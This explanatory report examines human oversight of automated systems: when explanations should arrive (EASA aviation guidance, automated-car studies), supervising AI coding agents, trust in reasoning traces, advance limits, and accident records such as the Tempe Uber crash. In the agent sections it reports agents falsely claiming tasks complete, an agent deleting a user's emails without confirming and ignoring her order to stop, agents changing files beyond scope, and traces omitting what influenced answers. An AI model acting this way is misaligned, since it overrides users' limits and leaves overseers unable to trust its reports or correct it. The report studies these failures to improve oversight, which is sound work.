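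Long experience with a system can further weaken a supervisor's independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually adopts its way of recognising patients in danger. Even when they override an alert, their judgement partly reflects what they have learned from the system. They may be very good at spotting departures from its usual behaviour but poor at noticing a mistake it has always made.

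Analysts who habitually follow the model will keep agreeing with it as it gets worse, so agreement rates can hide the decline.

Baum and Laux propose two remedies. The first is to have someone else review overall patterns, so that the organisation does not depend only on the front-line person. The second is to show the front-line person where their decisions differ from an independent benchmark. At the bank, a few analysts could judge a random sample of alerts each week without seeing the model's scores. The comparison would show whether the model is failing and whether analysts have stopped disagreeing with it.

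If two people oversee a system without a clear division of work, each may leave responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. Both overseers therefore need to know which faults they are each supposed to look for and who has the authority to stop the system.

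## Should an explanation come before, during or after the system acts?

A supervisor with the authority to stop a system must also understand the problem early enough to act. If the bank's supervisor learns at nine o'clock that a payment feed is faulty, the bank can still suspend its model, but by eleven the same information can only help to explain what went wrong.

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA treats timing as a separate design decision and sets the applicant two objectives:

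- EXP-15: define when the explanation will be available to the user, taking into account the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation.
- EXP-16: design the system so that the user can get an explanation, or more detail about one, on request.

### What people learn before they start

Pilots get some of their understanding of how a system works from training, perhaps months before a flight, and later use it to work out why the system has done something. EASA calls this *latent explainability*. Suppose pilots learn that low sun reflecting off wet ground lowers the confidence of the camera system that finds the runway. If its confidence drops on a wet evening, they can infer the likely reason. EASA adds that users could also learn before operation about any changes an airline has made to customise the system.

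Doctors have asked for similar information. Cai and colleagues (2019), in *"Hello AI"*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. Beyond the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know from the start what the model was good and bad at, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and its point of view, such as how strictly it graded borderline tissue. They compared this to knowing the habits of a colleague whose second opinion they seek. The interviews don't show whether this information would have improved their diagnoses.

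Latent explanations require no reading when the system acts, which makes them especially valuable in emergencies. However, they cover only the system's general behaviour, so a pilot can't learn from training that the camera lens is dirty today. The knowledge also goes out of date when the system changes. EASA's 2025 rule proposal would limit this problem because it does not allow certified systems to keep learning in service. EASA told Halldale that developers would have to introduce model updates through controlled and documented changes. An airline could then check at each update whether its pilots need new training.

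### Before, during and after an action

EASA recommends explaining an action beforehand if it affects how the operation proceeds. Its example is a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. Lowering the undercarriage changes the aircraft's performance, so the crew needs to know beforehand. Advance notice also prevents the crew from being startled and gives them time to react.

EASA leaves open whether the crew must acknowledge the message. If the wheels stay up until a pilot confirms, the explanation has to support a decision. If they come down unless a pilot objects, it also has to attract the pilot's attention in time to object.

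EASA says that the more information concerns short-term tactics, the more it belongs before the system acts. It wants users to receive information about strategy with long-term effects while the system is acting. For example, if a system steers around a storm, the crew needs to know about the turn before it begins, but the system can explain during the turn that the new route adds twelve minutes and leaves less fuel for a second landing attempt.

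EASA gives four cases in which an explanation can come afterwards:

- The situation was so urgent that an explanation in real time would have brought no benefit.
- The applicant programmed a later explanation for some justified reason.
- The user asks for it, either to understand more or because they had put the system on hold before it acted.
- The designers want to strengthen trust and bring the user's picture of the situation up to date.

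The second case is too broad to constrain applicants much. EASA does not define what counts as a justified reason, so an applicant could use this case to postpone an explanation that the crew needed earlier. A certifier should ask what the crew could have done with the information if they had received it before the system acted.

Explanations on request help with the trade-off between detail and time. A pilot can act on one line during a busy approach and ask for more detail when at cruising altitude. EASA also proposes that designers set a default level of detail, that users adjust it in advance, or that the system adapt it to the situation within limits fixed at design. But people ask for an explanation only if they suspect they need one. A warning that the system is outside its operating limits should therefore appear unprompted, even if the technical details are shown only on request.

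### The unfinished aviation rules

EXP-15 and EXP-16 are guidance, and EASA is still working on binding rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The consultation was to last three months, according to a trade-press report, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements, with a framework that it could later extend to other parts of aviation.

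Like the concept paper, the proposal classifies AI systems by their authority. It also initially limits how safety-critical a system may be. EASA told Halldale that operational explainability, meaning explanations for the people who use a system, is a key part of helping operators understand the system's limits and intervene safely. EASA does not mention the choice between explaining before, during or after an action in its public summaries, so the timing scheme may not become law in its present form.

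Pilots' representatives have a more basic objection to EASA's scheme, which allows for systems that act first and explain later. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority. On that view, explanations would always have to come before a human decision.

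EASA's terms of reference cover existing rules on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others. The planned second proposal is meant to link these rules to the new framework. EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in its paper for a September 2026 conference.

EASA is also revising its guidance, and took comments on the proposed third issue of its concept paper until 12 August 2026. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that it still defines operational explainability partly by whether information arrives at the right moment. The draft also introduces "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. That person may know nothing about the situation beforehand, so the alert has to describe what is happening as well as what to do.

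These arrangements may be years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that cooperate with people or act on their own while a person can override them. Until then, most explanations in certified aircraft will support a decision that a person makes.

### What experiments on automated cars have found

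*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given before and after an automated car acted. In a driving simulator where the car did all the driving, 32 people each experienced four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by a chance to approve or reject the action.

People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained its actions before taking them. Du and colleagues had also expected early explanations to reduce anxiety and mental workload, but found no difference in either. With only 32 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

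The result is about acceptance more than safety. Nobody needed to take control of the car, so the experiment could not show whether an early explanation helps people intervene. Higher trust is useful only if the car is reliable. If the car is about to make a mistake, an explanation that reassures the driver may delay their reaction.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes an earlier study by Haspiel and colleagues (2018), which also found that drivers preferred explanations just before an action. Haspiel was an author of both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

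Another frequently cited experiment, by Koo and colleagues (2015), varied the content of explanations but not their timing. Drivers heard why the car was acting, how it was acting, or both, and Du and colleagues point out that every explanation came before the car acted. Drivers who heard both drove most safely, and those who heard only how the car was acting drove least safely. An explanation given before the car acts can therefore still make driving less safe if it leaves out the reason.

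An explanation given afterwards may instead prepare the user for the next action. Körber and colleagues (2018) told drivers why the car had asked them to take over, but only after the request. According to Du and colleagues, this did not significantly raise trust, but drivers felt that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better. A driver who understands one takeover may recognise the next one sooner, so an explanation after one action can become what EASA calls latent explainability for another.

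*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* cites an on-road study by Kim and colleagues in which users preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to continuous information about the car's behaviour. Users have the least time to absorb an explanation in these situations, so a designer can give them a brief warning at the time and the reasons once the danger has passed.

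*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), a more recent experiment, tested when a car should keep quiet. In virtual reality, 41 people rode as passengers in a fully automated car. They watched the road, used a phone with occasional breaks, or watched a video on the phone without a break. In one half of the session, a voice commented on every event as it began. In the other half, the voice spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

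Passengers found the selective voice more appropriate and much less disruptive, but they did not trust it more. A passenger watching a pedestrian cross can already see why the car has stopped, but one looking at a phone may need to be told. If the information will still be useful later, the system can wait for a break in the passenger's activity.

The researchers chose the voice's response to each event in advance, so the experiment did not test whether a car can judge the right moment by itself. It also compared speaking at once with only one alternative per event. For the blocked drop-off point, for example, the alternative was a delayed message, so the experiment could not show whether silence would have worked better. The participants were passengers with no decision to make, so the results provide little evidence about a driver who may have to brake.

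### Deciding before seeing the advice

EASA organises explanations around the moment when the system acts. For a person who must approve an output, it also matters whether the explanation arrives before or after they form their own view. A doctor can make a diagnosis from a scan, then see the model's advice and its explanation, and still change the diagnosis before signing the report. Here the explanation comes after the doctor's first judgement but before anything takes effect.

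Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of arrangement in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. They compared three designs meant to make people think before accepting advice:

- People made their own decision first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.
- People had to wait before the advice appeared.
- People saw the advice only if they asked for it.

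Together, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and its explanation straight away. So changing when advice appears can help even where adding an explanation does not. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that chooses a design by user satisfaction could easily reject the one that helps people catch the most errors.

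These designs also take time. If the bank's analysts spent an extra two minutes on a first judgement of each of their 200 daily alerts, this would take 6.7 of their 28 hours, almost a quarter. The bank might ask for a first judgement only on doubtful or high-value alerts. If analysts already open the account and check the payments before they decide, the bank could hide the explanation until they have done so, which would add little time.

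### How much explanation fits into the time left?

An explanation can change an action only if the person has time to take it in, decide what to do and intervene:

time to read or hear + time to decide + time to intervene < time remaining

The time remaining to intervene runs from when the explanation appears to the last moment when an intervention could still change the result. That moment may come well before the harm. Having enough time is necessary but not sufficient, since a person may still misunderstand the explanation or make the wrong decision.

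Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stopped cyclist whom its automatic brakes will not respond to, so the driver has to brake. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the warning starts 60 metres from the cyclist, the driver must be braking within 35 metres, or 1.75 seconds. If deciding takes 1 second and moving a foot to the brake takes half a second, a quarter of a second is left for the message. A car that speaks 2.5 words a second needs 0.4 seconds for each word, so it can't finish one in that time.

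| Distance when the warning starts | Time until the driver must be braking | Time left for the message | Longest complete message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.75 s | 0.25 s | No words |
| 100 m | 3.75 s | 2.25 s | 5 words |
| 140 m | 5.75 s | 4.25 s | 10 words |

At 60 metres, only a signal the driver already understands, such as a tone learned in training, has a chance of working. The system can give its reasons after the car has stopped. At this speed, every extra 8 metres of warning gives time for about one more word, so earlier detection may help the driver more than a better explanation. The steps can overlap, because a driver may start to brake before the message ends. This makes "Brake, cyclist ahead" better than "Cyclist ahead, brake".

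Suppose a larger bank's model closes 100 low-scoring alerts every 15 minutes, evenly spread. Each closure becomes final after 30 minutes, and suspending the model reverses any closure that is not yet final. The supervisor's display updates every 15 minutes. When it shows a sudden rise in closures, the supervisor needs 4 minutes to read the explanation, 12 to check the payment feed and decide, and 2 to suspend the model. These steps take 18 minutes, so the supervisor can reverse only closures that were less than 12 minutes old when the display updated. Of the latest 100 closures, 20 become final before the suspension takes effect.

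A more detailed explanation that takes 10 minutes to read would raise the total to 24 minutes, and 60 of the 100 closures would become final. The extra detail would have to improve the supervisor's decision considerably to make up for this.

The supervisor can avoid much of this trade-off by suspending the model before reading the full explanation. If reading a one-line alert takes a minute and suspending the model takes two, all 100 closures are still reversible. If the alarm turns out to be false and the check takes fifteen minutes, about 100 new alerts have to wait that long for a decision, which is probably a minor problem for a bank. The driver approaching the cyclist can likewise brake first and find out why afterwards. This is usually safer than waiting for the reason, although a needless emergency stop can cause a collision from behind.

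## What must be explained when an AI agent acts over many steps?

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A supervisor can often stop a system first and ask for reasons afterwards, but this is harder once an agent has taken many actions. Anyone who stops an agent partway through a task needs to know what it was trying to do, what it has changed so far and which of those changes they can undo.

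An agent can have a sound reason for each action and still go wrong over the whole run. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of items an hour. It has a decent reason for each meeting it declines, such as that the slot is taken. Over a week, however, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would never have agreed to this, but she can detect it only by comparing many decisions, as with a bank that treats a whole group unfairly. She needs to see how many requests the agent refused from each kind of sender.

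The chance of error also grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for real agents, which repair some of their own mistakes. If just one of the 100 steps is wrong, a supervisor who checks ten at random has a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

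The problem grows when one person supervises several agents. Suppose a developer runs three, and each asks for approval every two minutes. The developer then gets 90 requests an hour and can spend at most 40 seconds on each, even if they do no other work.

### Why approving every step breaks down

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of agent actions through the company's public API. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve every command and edit before carrying it out.

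Many users stop reading permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The paper also cites a finding that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of requests, though an approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

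Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't always check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because an agent can read a password file without leaving any sign of it in the finished code.

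General warnings about risk may not help much either. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff does give them something concrete to check.

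Approval prompts usually show a command rather than its effects on the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 problem reports it analyses. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval ("YOLO mode"), and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports fall into both groups.

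### Watching and interrupting

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40 per cent. The share of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work) that users interrupt also rises, from 5 to about 9 per cent.

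Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users monitor actively and step in when it matters. That may be right, but users may also interrupt more because agents that act without approval go wrong more often. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the mistakes users missed, so the figures don't show how well users catch mistakes.

Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people can watch a screen attentively for that long. Approval also becomes rarer as tasks get harder. On the public interface, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

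People interrupt an agent more often because it is doing the wrong thing than because a command looks dangerous. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, 54 per cent when it chose a poor approach and 51 per cent when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 per cent intervened because of a risky command. A supervisor therefore needs to see how the work compares with the request, which a list of commands shows poorly.

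The agent can also stop by itself. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of the stops it initiated, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such a question shows the user where the instructions were unclear before the agent acts on a guess. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

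The evidence on how closely people watch agents is mixed. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2 per cent of respondents said they stay involved and interrupt or redirect the agent when necessary. But Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched an agent at work. The developers gave agents small tasks, checked the results, and noticed trouble from crude signs such as an unusually long run. Twelve of them worked at the same company as the researchers. The findings may differ because tasks have become longer since then, or because people overstate their vigilance in surveys.

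Some software teams supervise agents in layers. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, describe three: written specifications that guide the agent, automatic checks that reject faulty code, and people who judge what neither can capture. They draw on a survey of 50 practitioners and interviews with five, one of whom is a co-author, so the pattern is suggestive at best. One interviewee said that reviewing generated code takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described a project in which generated code piled up for months without enough review, until the team had to rebuild a major feature from scratch.

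The human layer in this scheme depends on what one interviewee called operational explainability, a term EASA uses in a different sense. People must be able to diagnose the system and reconstruct how it works when they need to, using logs and diagrams, but they don't have to understand every line. The standard varies with the stakes, so someone must understand every statement in a database migration, while a short-lived prototype may not need line-by-line understanding.

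*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that such safeguards must match the authority an organisation gives its agents. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey did not match safeguards to authority in this way. Those who gave agents more autonomy used no more safeguards than the rest and often approved more actions without close review.

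### One coding task from plan to review

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records and prevent new ones. (The example and its figures are invented.)

The agent first proposes a plan to treat records with the same email address as one customer, merge them, delete the duplicates and change the sign-up form. The developer needs to know what the agent has assumed, which alternatives it rejected, what files and data it will touch, and which steps are irreversible. The assumption about email addresses is wrong, because the shop lets families share one. The developer can correct it in a sentence at this stage, but might need days to do so after the merge.

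The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put effort into planning for this reason, but found it hard to know how much detail an agent needs. The agent often lacked information that seemed obvious to them. A good plan therefore lists what the instructions left unspecified and how the agent has filled each gap.

During the run, the developer mainly needs to see where the agent departs from the plan. They agreed to changes in four files, and after twenty minutes the agent has changed eleven. A scrolling list of commands would hide this, but one line is enough to show it: "11 files changed, 4 planned; invoicing added because it uses the old customer numbers." The developer can then decide whether the extra changes are justified. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59 per cent of developers who had interrupted agents for doing too much wanted the agent to check in when it left the plan,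 compared with 34 per cent of the others.

If the developer stops the run, they also need a list of the changes the agent has already made. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees found that redirecting an agent midway didn't work well, so they rewrote the prompt and started again. Restarting is safe only if the developer knows what the first attempt changed.

The agent then asks to run `cleanup.py --apply` to delete the spare records. The developer can learn almost nothing from the command itself. A better prompt would describe the effect: "Permanently delete 1,840 customer records from the live database. 212 of them have orders from the past year. The last backup was at 02:00, and restoring it would lose today's orders." The 212 recent customers strongly suggest that not all of these records are spare, so the developer asks for a list before approving.

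Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings where recovery is difficult. Few prompts may need the stronger warnings, since Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions on its public interface are irreversible. At that rate, a run of 250 actions would contain two irreversible ones, and the developer could spend several minutes on each. The estimate is rough because Anthropic had Claude classify each action without seeing the rest of the run.

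A developer who refuses an agent's request needs to know how the agent interprets the refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A refusal could mean "don't run this script" or "don't delete any customers", and the prompt should let the user choose between them.

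At the end, the agent reports that the work is complete and all tests pass. The developer should not rely on this report alone, since 41 per cent of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey often encountered agents that declared a task finished when parts were missing or broken. The developer needs a comparison with the original request that covers what the agent did, what it left undone, what else it changed and which checks it ran. An investigator might later also need the full log.

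Passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct if the agent wrote both. If the code and the tests both treat two people who share an email address as one customer, the tests will pass despite the mistake. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study often took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. The agent wrote the plan before it started, so the plan can't show where the agent later departed from it. A summary drawn from the actual changes is a better guide to what the agent did. After each correction, the developer also needs a comparison with the version they last reviewed, or they have to read everything again.

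### Can a supervisor rely on the reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace seems well suited to supervision because it is in ordinary language and can appear before the agent acts, but even a completely faithful trace may go unread. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.0 per cent of respondents said they check the trace, the logs or the sequence of actions, while 42.1 per cent sometimes skip the reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information.

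Traces also do not always mention what influenced a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If adding the hint moved a model to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Traces that left out the hint were on average longer than those that included it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

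A trace that omits the hint may still justify the answer well enough for someone who can check it, but a supervisor who wants to predict what the agent will do next needs to know what actually influenced it.

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages don't describe the agents people use now. Evidence published in 2026 is less direct but also gives reason for caution. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which some live agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10 per cent of the time but still sounded confident. Anthropic also searched inside Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it recognised tests without saying so, which would have been unnecessary if traces were complete.

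The case for relying on traces is stronger when the task is hard. A model can use a remark about a professor without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the remark down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluator METR repeated the experiment with clues that took real computation to use, and the traces nearly always showed that the model had used the clue. Chen and colleagues had found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The two results are compatible because a simple hint lets a model skip the hard question, whereas a complex clue requires work, which the model usually does in the trace.

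Supervisors can therefore rely more on what a trace contains than on what it leaves out. If the shop's agent writes "no recent backup found, continuing anyway", the developer has good reason to stop it, but if the trace doesn't include anything about backups, the developer still has to check. Because people skip much of this text, other software can do some of the reading. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees uses additional agents to detect when an agent has departed from its plan, so that a person can concentrate on those cases.

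### Setting limits before the agent starts

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about half the respondents said they limit what an agent can do before it starts. This is the core of anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits in advance and revises them with experience. Baum and colleagues call the complete set of limits a *normative agenda*, and give it four kinds of content. For the research leader's email agent, they could look like this:

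- Purposes: answer routine messages and keep good relations with collaborators.
- Authorisation boundaries: the agent may decline meetings but may not forward unpublished manuscripts.
- Considerations for cases that no rule settles: supervising students matters more than helping journalists.
- Escalation triggers: ask when a request is unusual, or when refusals to students pass a certain number.

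The research leader then needs to know how the agent interprets these limits. She may regard a draft shared with two colleagues as unpublished, while the agent treats it as public. She also needs to know which limits the software enforces. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and no separate mechanism blocked the deletions.

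Enforced limits can still allow more than the person intended. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent also changed others.

Baum and colleagues suggest trying out a draft agenda in a simulation before the agent acts for real. They also borrow a test from philosophy, by which a system responds to a reason only if changing the reason would change its behavior. The research leader could send the agent identical meeting requests from a student and a journalist, then reverse the priority between them and see whether the replies change. She would learn more from this than from asking the agent whether it has understood.

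The paper sets three requirements for the technology behind such an arrangement:

- *Articulability*: the person can express limits as reasons that allow exceptions, and not only as a fixed list of rules.
- *Inspectability*: the person can compare the agent's record with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. A million justifications that only a machine can read would not meet this requirement.
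- *Modifiability*: when the person revises a limit, the change reliably takes effect before the next review, without a full retraining of the model.

An experiment by Yan shows how limits can fail when people don't know what those limits will cover. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred ten to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

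| Arrangement | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The experiment can't show why they approved more than the other groups. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically reliable. No real money or data was at stake.

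For access to private information, 23 of 35 people chose the rule "ask". "Never" would have blocked two excessive actions without hindering the user's tasks, since none of that day's tasks required private information, but people had no way of knowing this when they set the rule. Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would refer to them for approval, and how often that would happen. Participants in all three groups felt firmly in control, so an organisation can't judge the limits it sets on an agent by how confident its staff feel.

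Baum and colleagues argue that the agenda for anticipatory oversight must be explicit and open to revision, but need not be complete, since nobody can foresee every case. The person's role already supplies much of it, such as an employer's rules on confidentiality. Escalation triggers return unfamiliar cases to the person, and regular inspection reveals what the person forgot to include. For example, the research leader may realise how much she cares about supervising students only when she sees the week's refusals.

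Baum and colleagues hold that she must answer even for harm she could not have foreseen, because she had the chance to take precautions against harm of that type. She isn't necessarily to blame, since she may have a good excuse.

This reply works well for harm that people can notice and repair. The research leader can apologise to the students, offer them new appointments and change the rule. The reply is weaker when the first unforeseen case does lasting damage. Nobody can recall a confidential manuscript once the agent has sent it to a competitor, and an escalation trigger helps only if the agent recognises the case as unusual. Approval in advance is still safer for such actions, provided the requests are rare enough for the person to read them.

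Baum and colleagues see anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention while the agent is running. They argue that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents if the technology cannot yet meet the three requirements, and they acknowledge that written limits and scheduled reviews can create an illusion of control. One way to test for this is to check what the reviews have changed. If months of inspections have never led anyone to revise a limit, either the original limits were very well drafted or nobody is reading the records carefully.

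## What do investigators need after something has gone wrong?

Even an organisation that sets sensible limits and reviews them regularly may have to find out why a system did harm. An investigator usually has weeks or months to do this, far longer than an operator has, but can use only the evidence that survives.

The investigator has to find out what happened, why the system produced this particular output, and why the organisation let the output cause harm. Suppose a patient dies in the hospital whose AI tool missed bleeds on images from a new scanner. The stored scan, the tool's output and the times staff opened them show what happened. Tests may then trace the missed bleed to the scanner, but the investigator needs meeting notes, purchasing records and interviews to find out why the hospital connected the scanner without checking the tool first.

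McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, list accident investigators as a separate audience from courts and insurers because investigators look for ways to prevent the next accident. They also argue that an explanation of a model eventually leads back to decisions people made. For example, a post-hoc method may show that a model gave one feature a large weight. The model did so because the feature made its predictions more accurate in training, but the developers chose the training data and decided which errors to tolerate.

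### The record has to exist before the accident

A recorder can help crash investigators only if it was installed before the crash. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had data from two sets of recorders. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's factory-fitted modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Uber's equipment had recorded the whole trip, including what the software detected, what it planned to do and where the operator was looking. With the factory modules alone, investigators would have known the car's speed but not why it failed to brake.

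EASA makes recording part of the design. Its concept paper on machine learning sets the applicant two objectives:

- EXP-08: include the results of the confidence and limit checks in the recorded data.
- EXP-09: provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after operations, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user.

EASA names three uses for this data: monitoring by the organisation that uses the system, monitoring by the applicant, and accident reconstruction by official investigators. One recording system may serve all three, but only accident investigation requires a recorder that survives a crash.

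For an investigation, the data must be sufficient to do the following:

- reconstruct the sequence of inputs to the system and outputs from it;
- identify when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down;
- identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident.

The second item may require voice recordings or images of what the user did at their workstation. Recording must start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. An airborne recorder must keep its data for long periods without power, and investigators need tools to find the recorder and read its memory if it is damaged.

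The usefulness of these requirements depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole car, its inputs are sensor readings and its outputs are steering and braking. If it is the part that recognises objects, its outputs include labels such as "bicycle". The Tempe investigation depended on those labels, so an applicant who records only the whole car's inputs and outputs could leave investigators with much less evidence.

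The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper extends to operations in which the user is remote or absent. When the user is remote, an onboard recorder would capture only one side of any exchange between the user and the system.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka made a similar proposal for robots in 2017. They called for an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder, that continuously stores sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 separately for each audience, including accident investigators. A buyer can therefore ask for a high level for investigators even if ordinary users need much less.

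### What happened in Tempe

The NTSB establishes the sequence of events before it decides on a cause. Its page on a more recent collision between a Waymo automated car and a student pedestrian describes the injuries and the car's driving system but leaves the probable cause open. The Tempe investigation took 20 months.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90. On the night of the crash, the car was following a test route with one operator in the driver's seat. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour when it first detected her.

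| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
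| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

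The car detected the woman in plenty of time but did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Its software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of objects of that type, such as driving along a lane. Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, although a few observations of her moving sideways might have revealed that she was crossing. It also assumed that pedestrians would cross only at crosswalks.

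This explanation concerns the design of the whole system more than how any model works internally. The NTSB is less clear about why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one place it attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, and in another it says only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Investigators could recommend safer testing without settling the question, because a safe design has to allow for some wrong labels.

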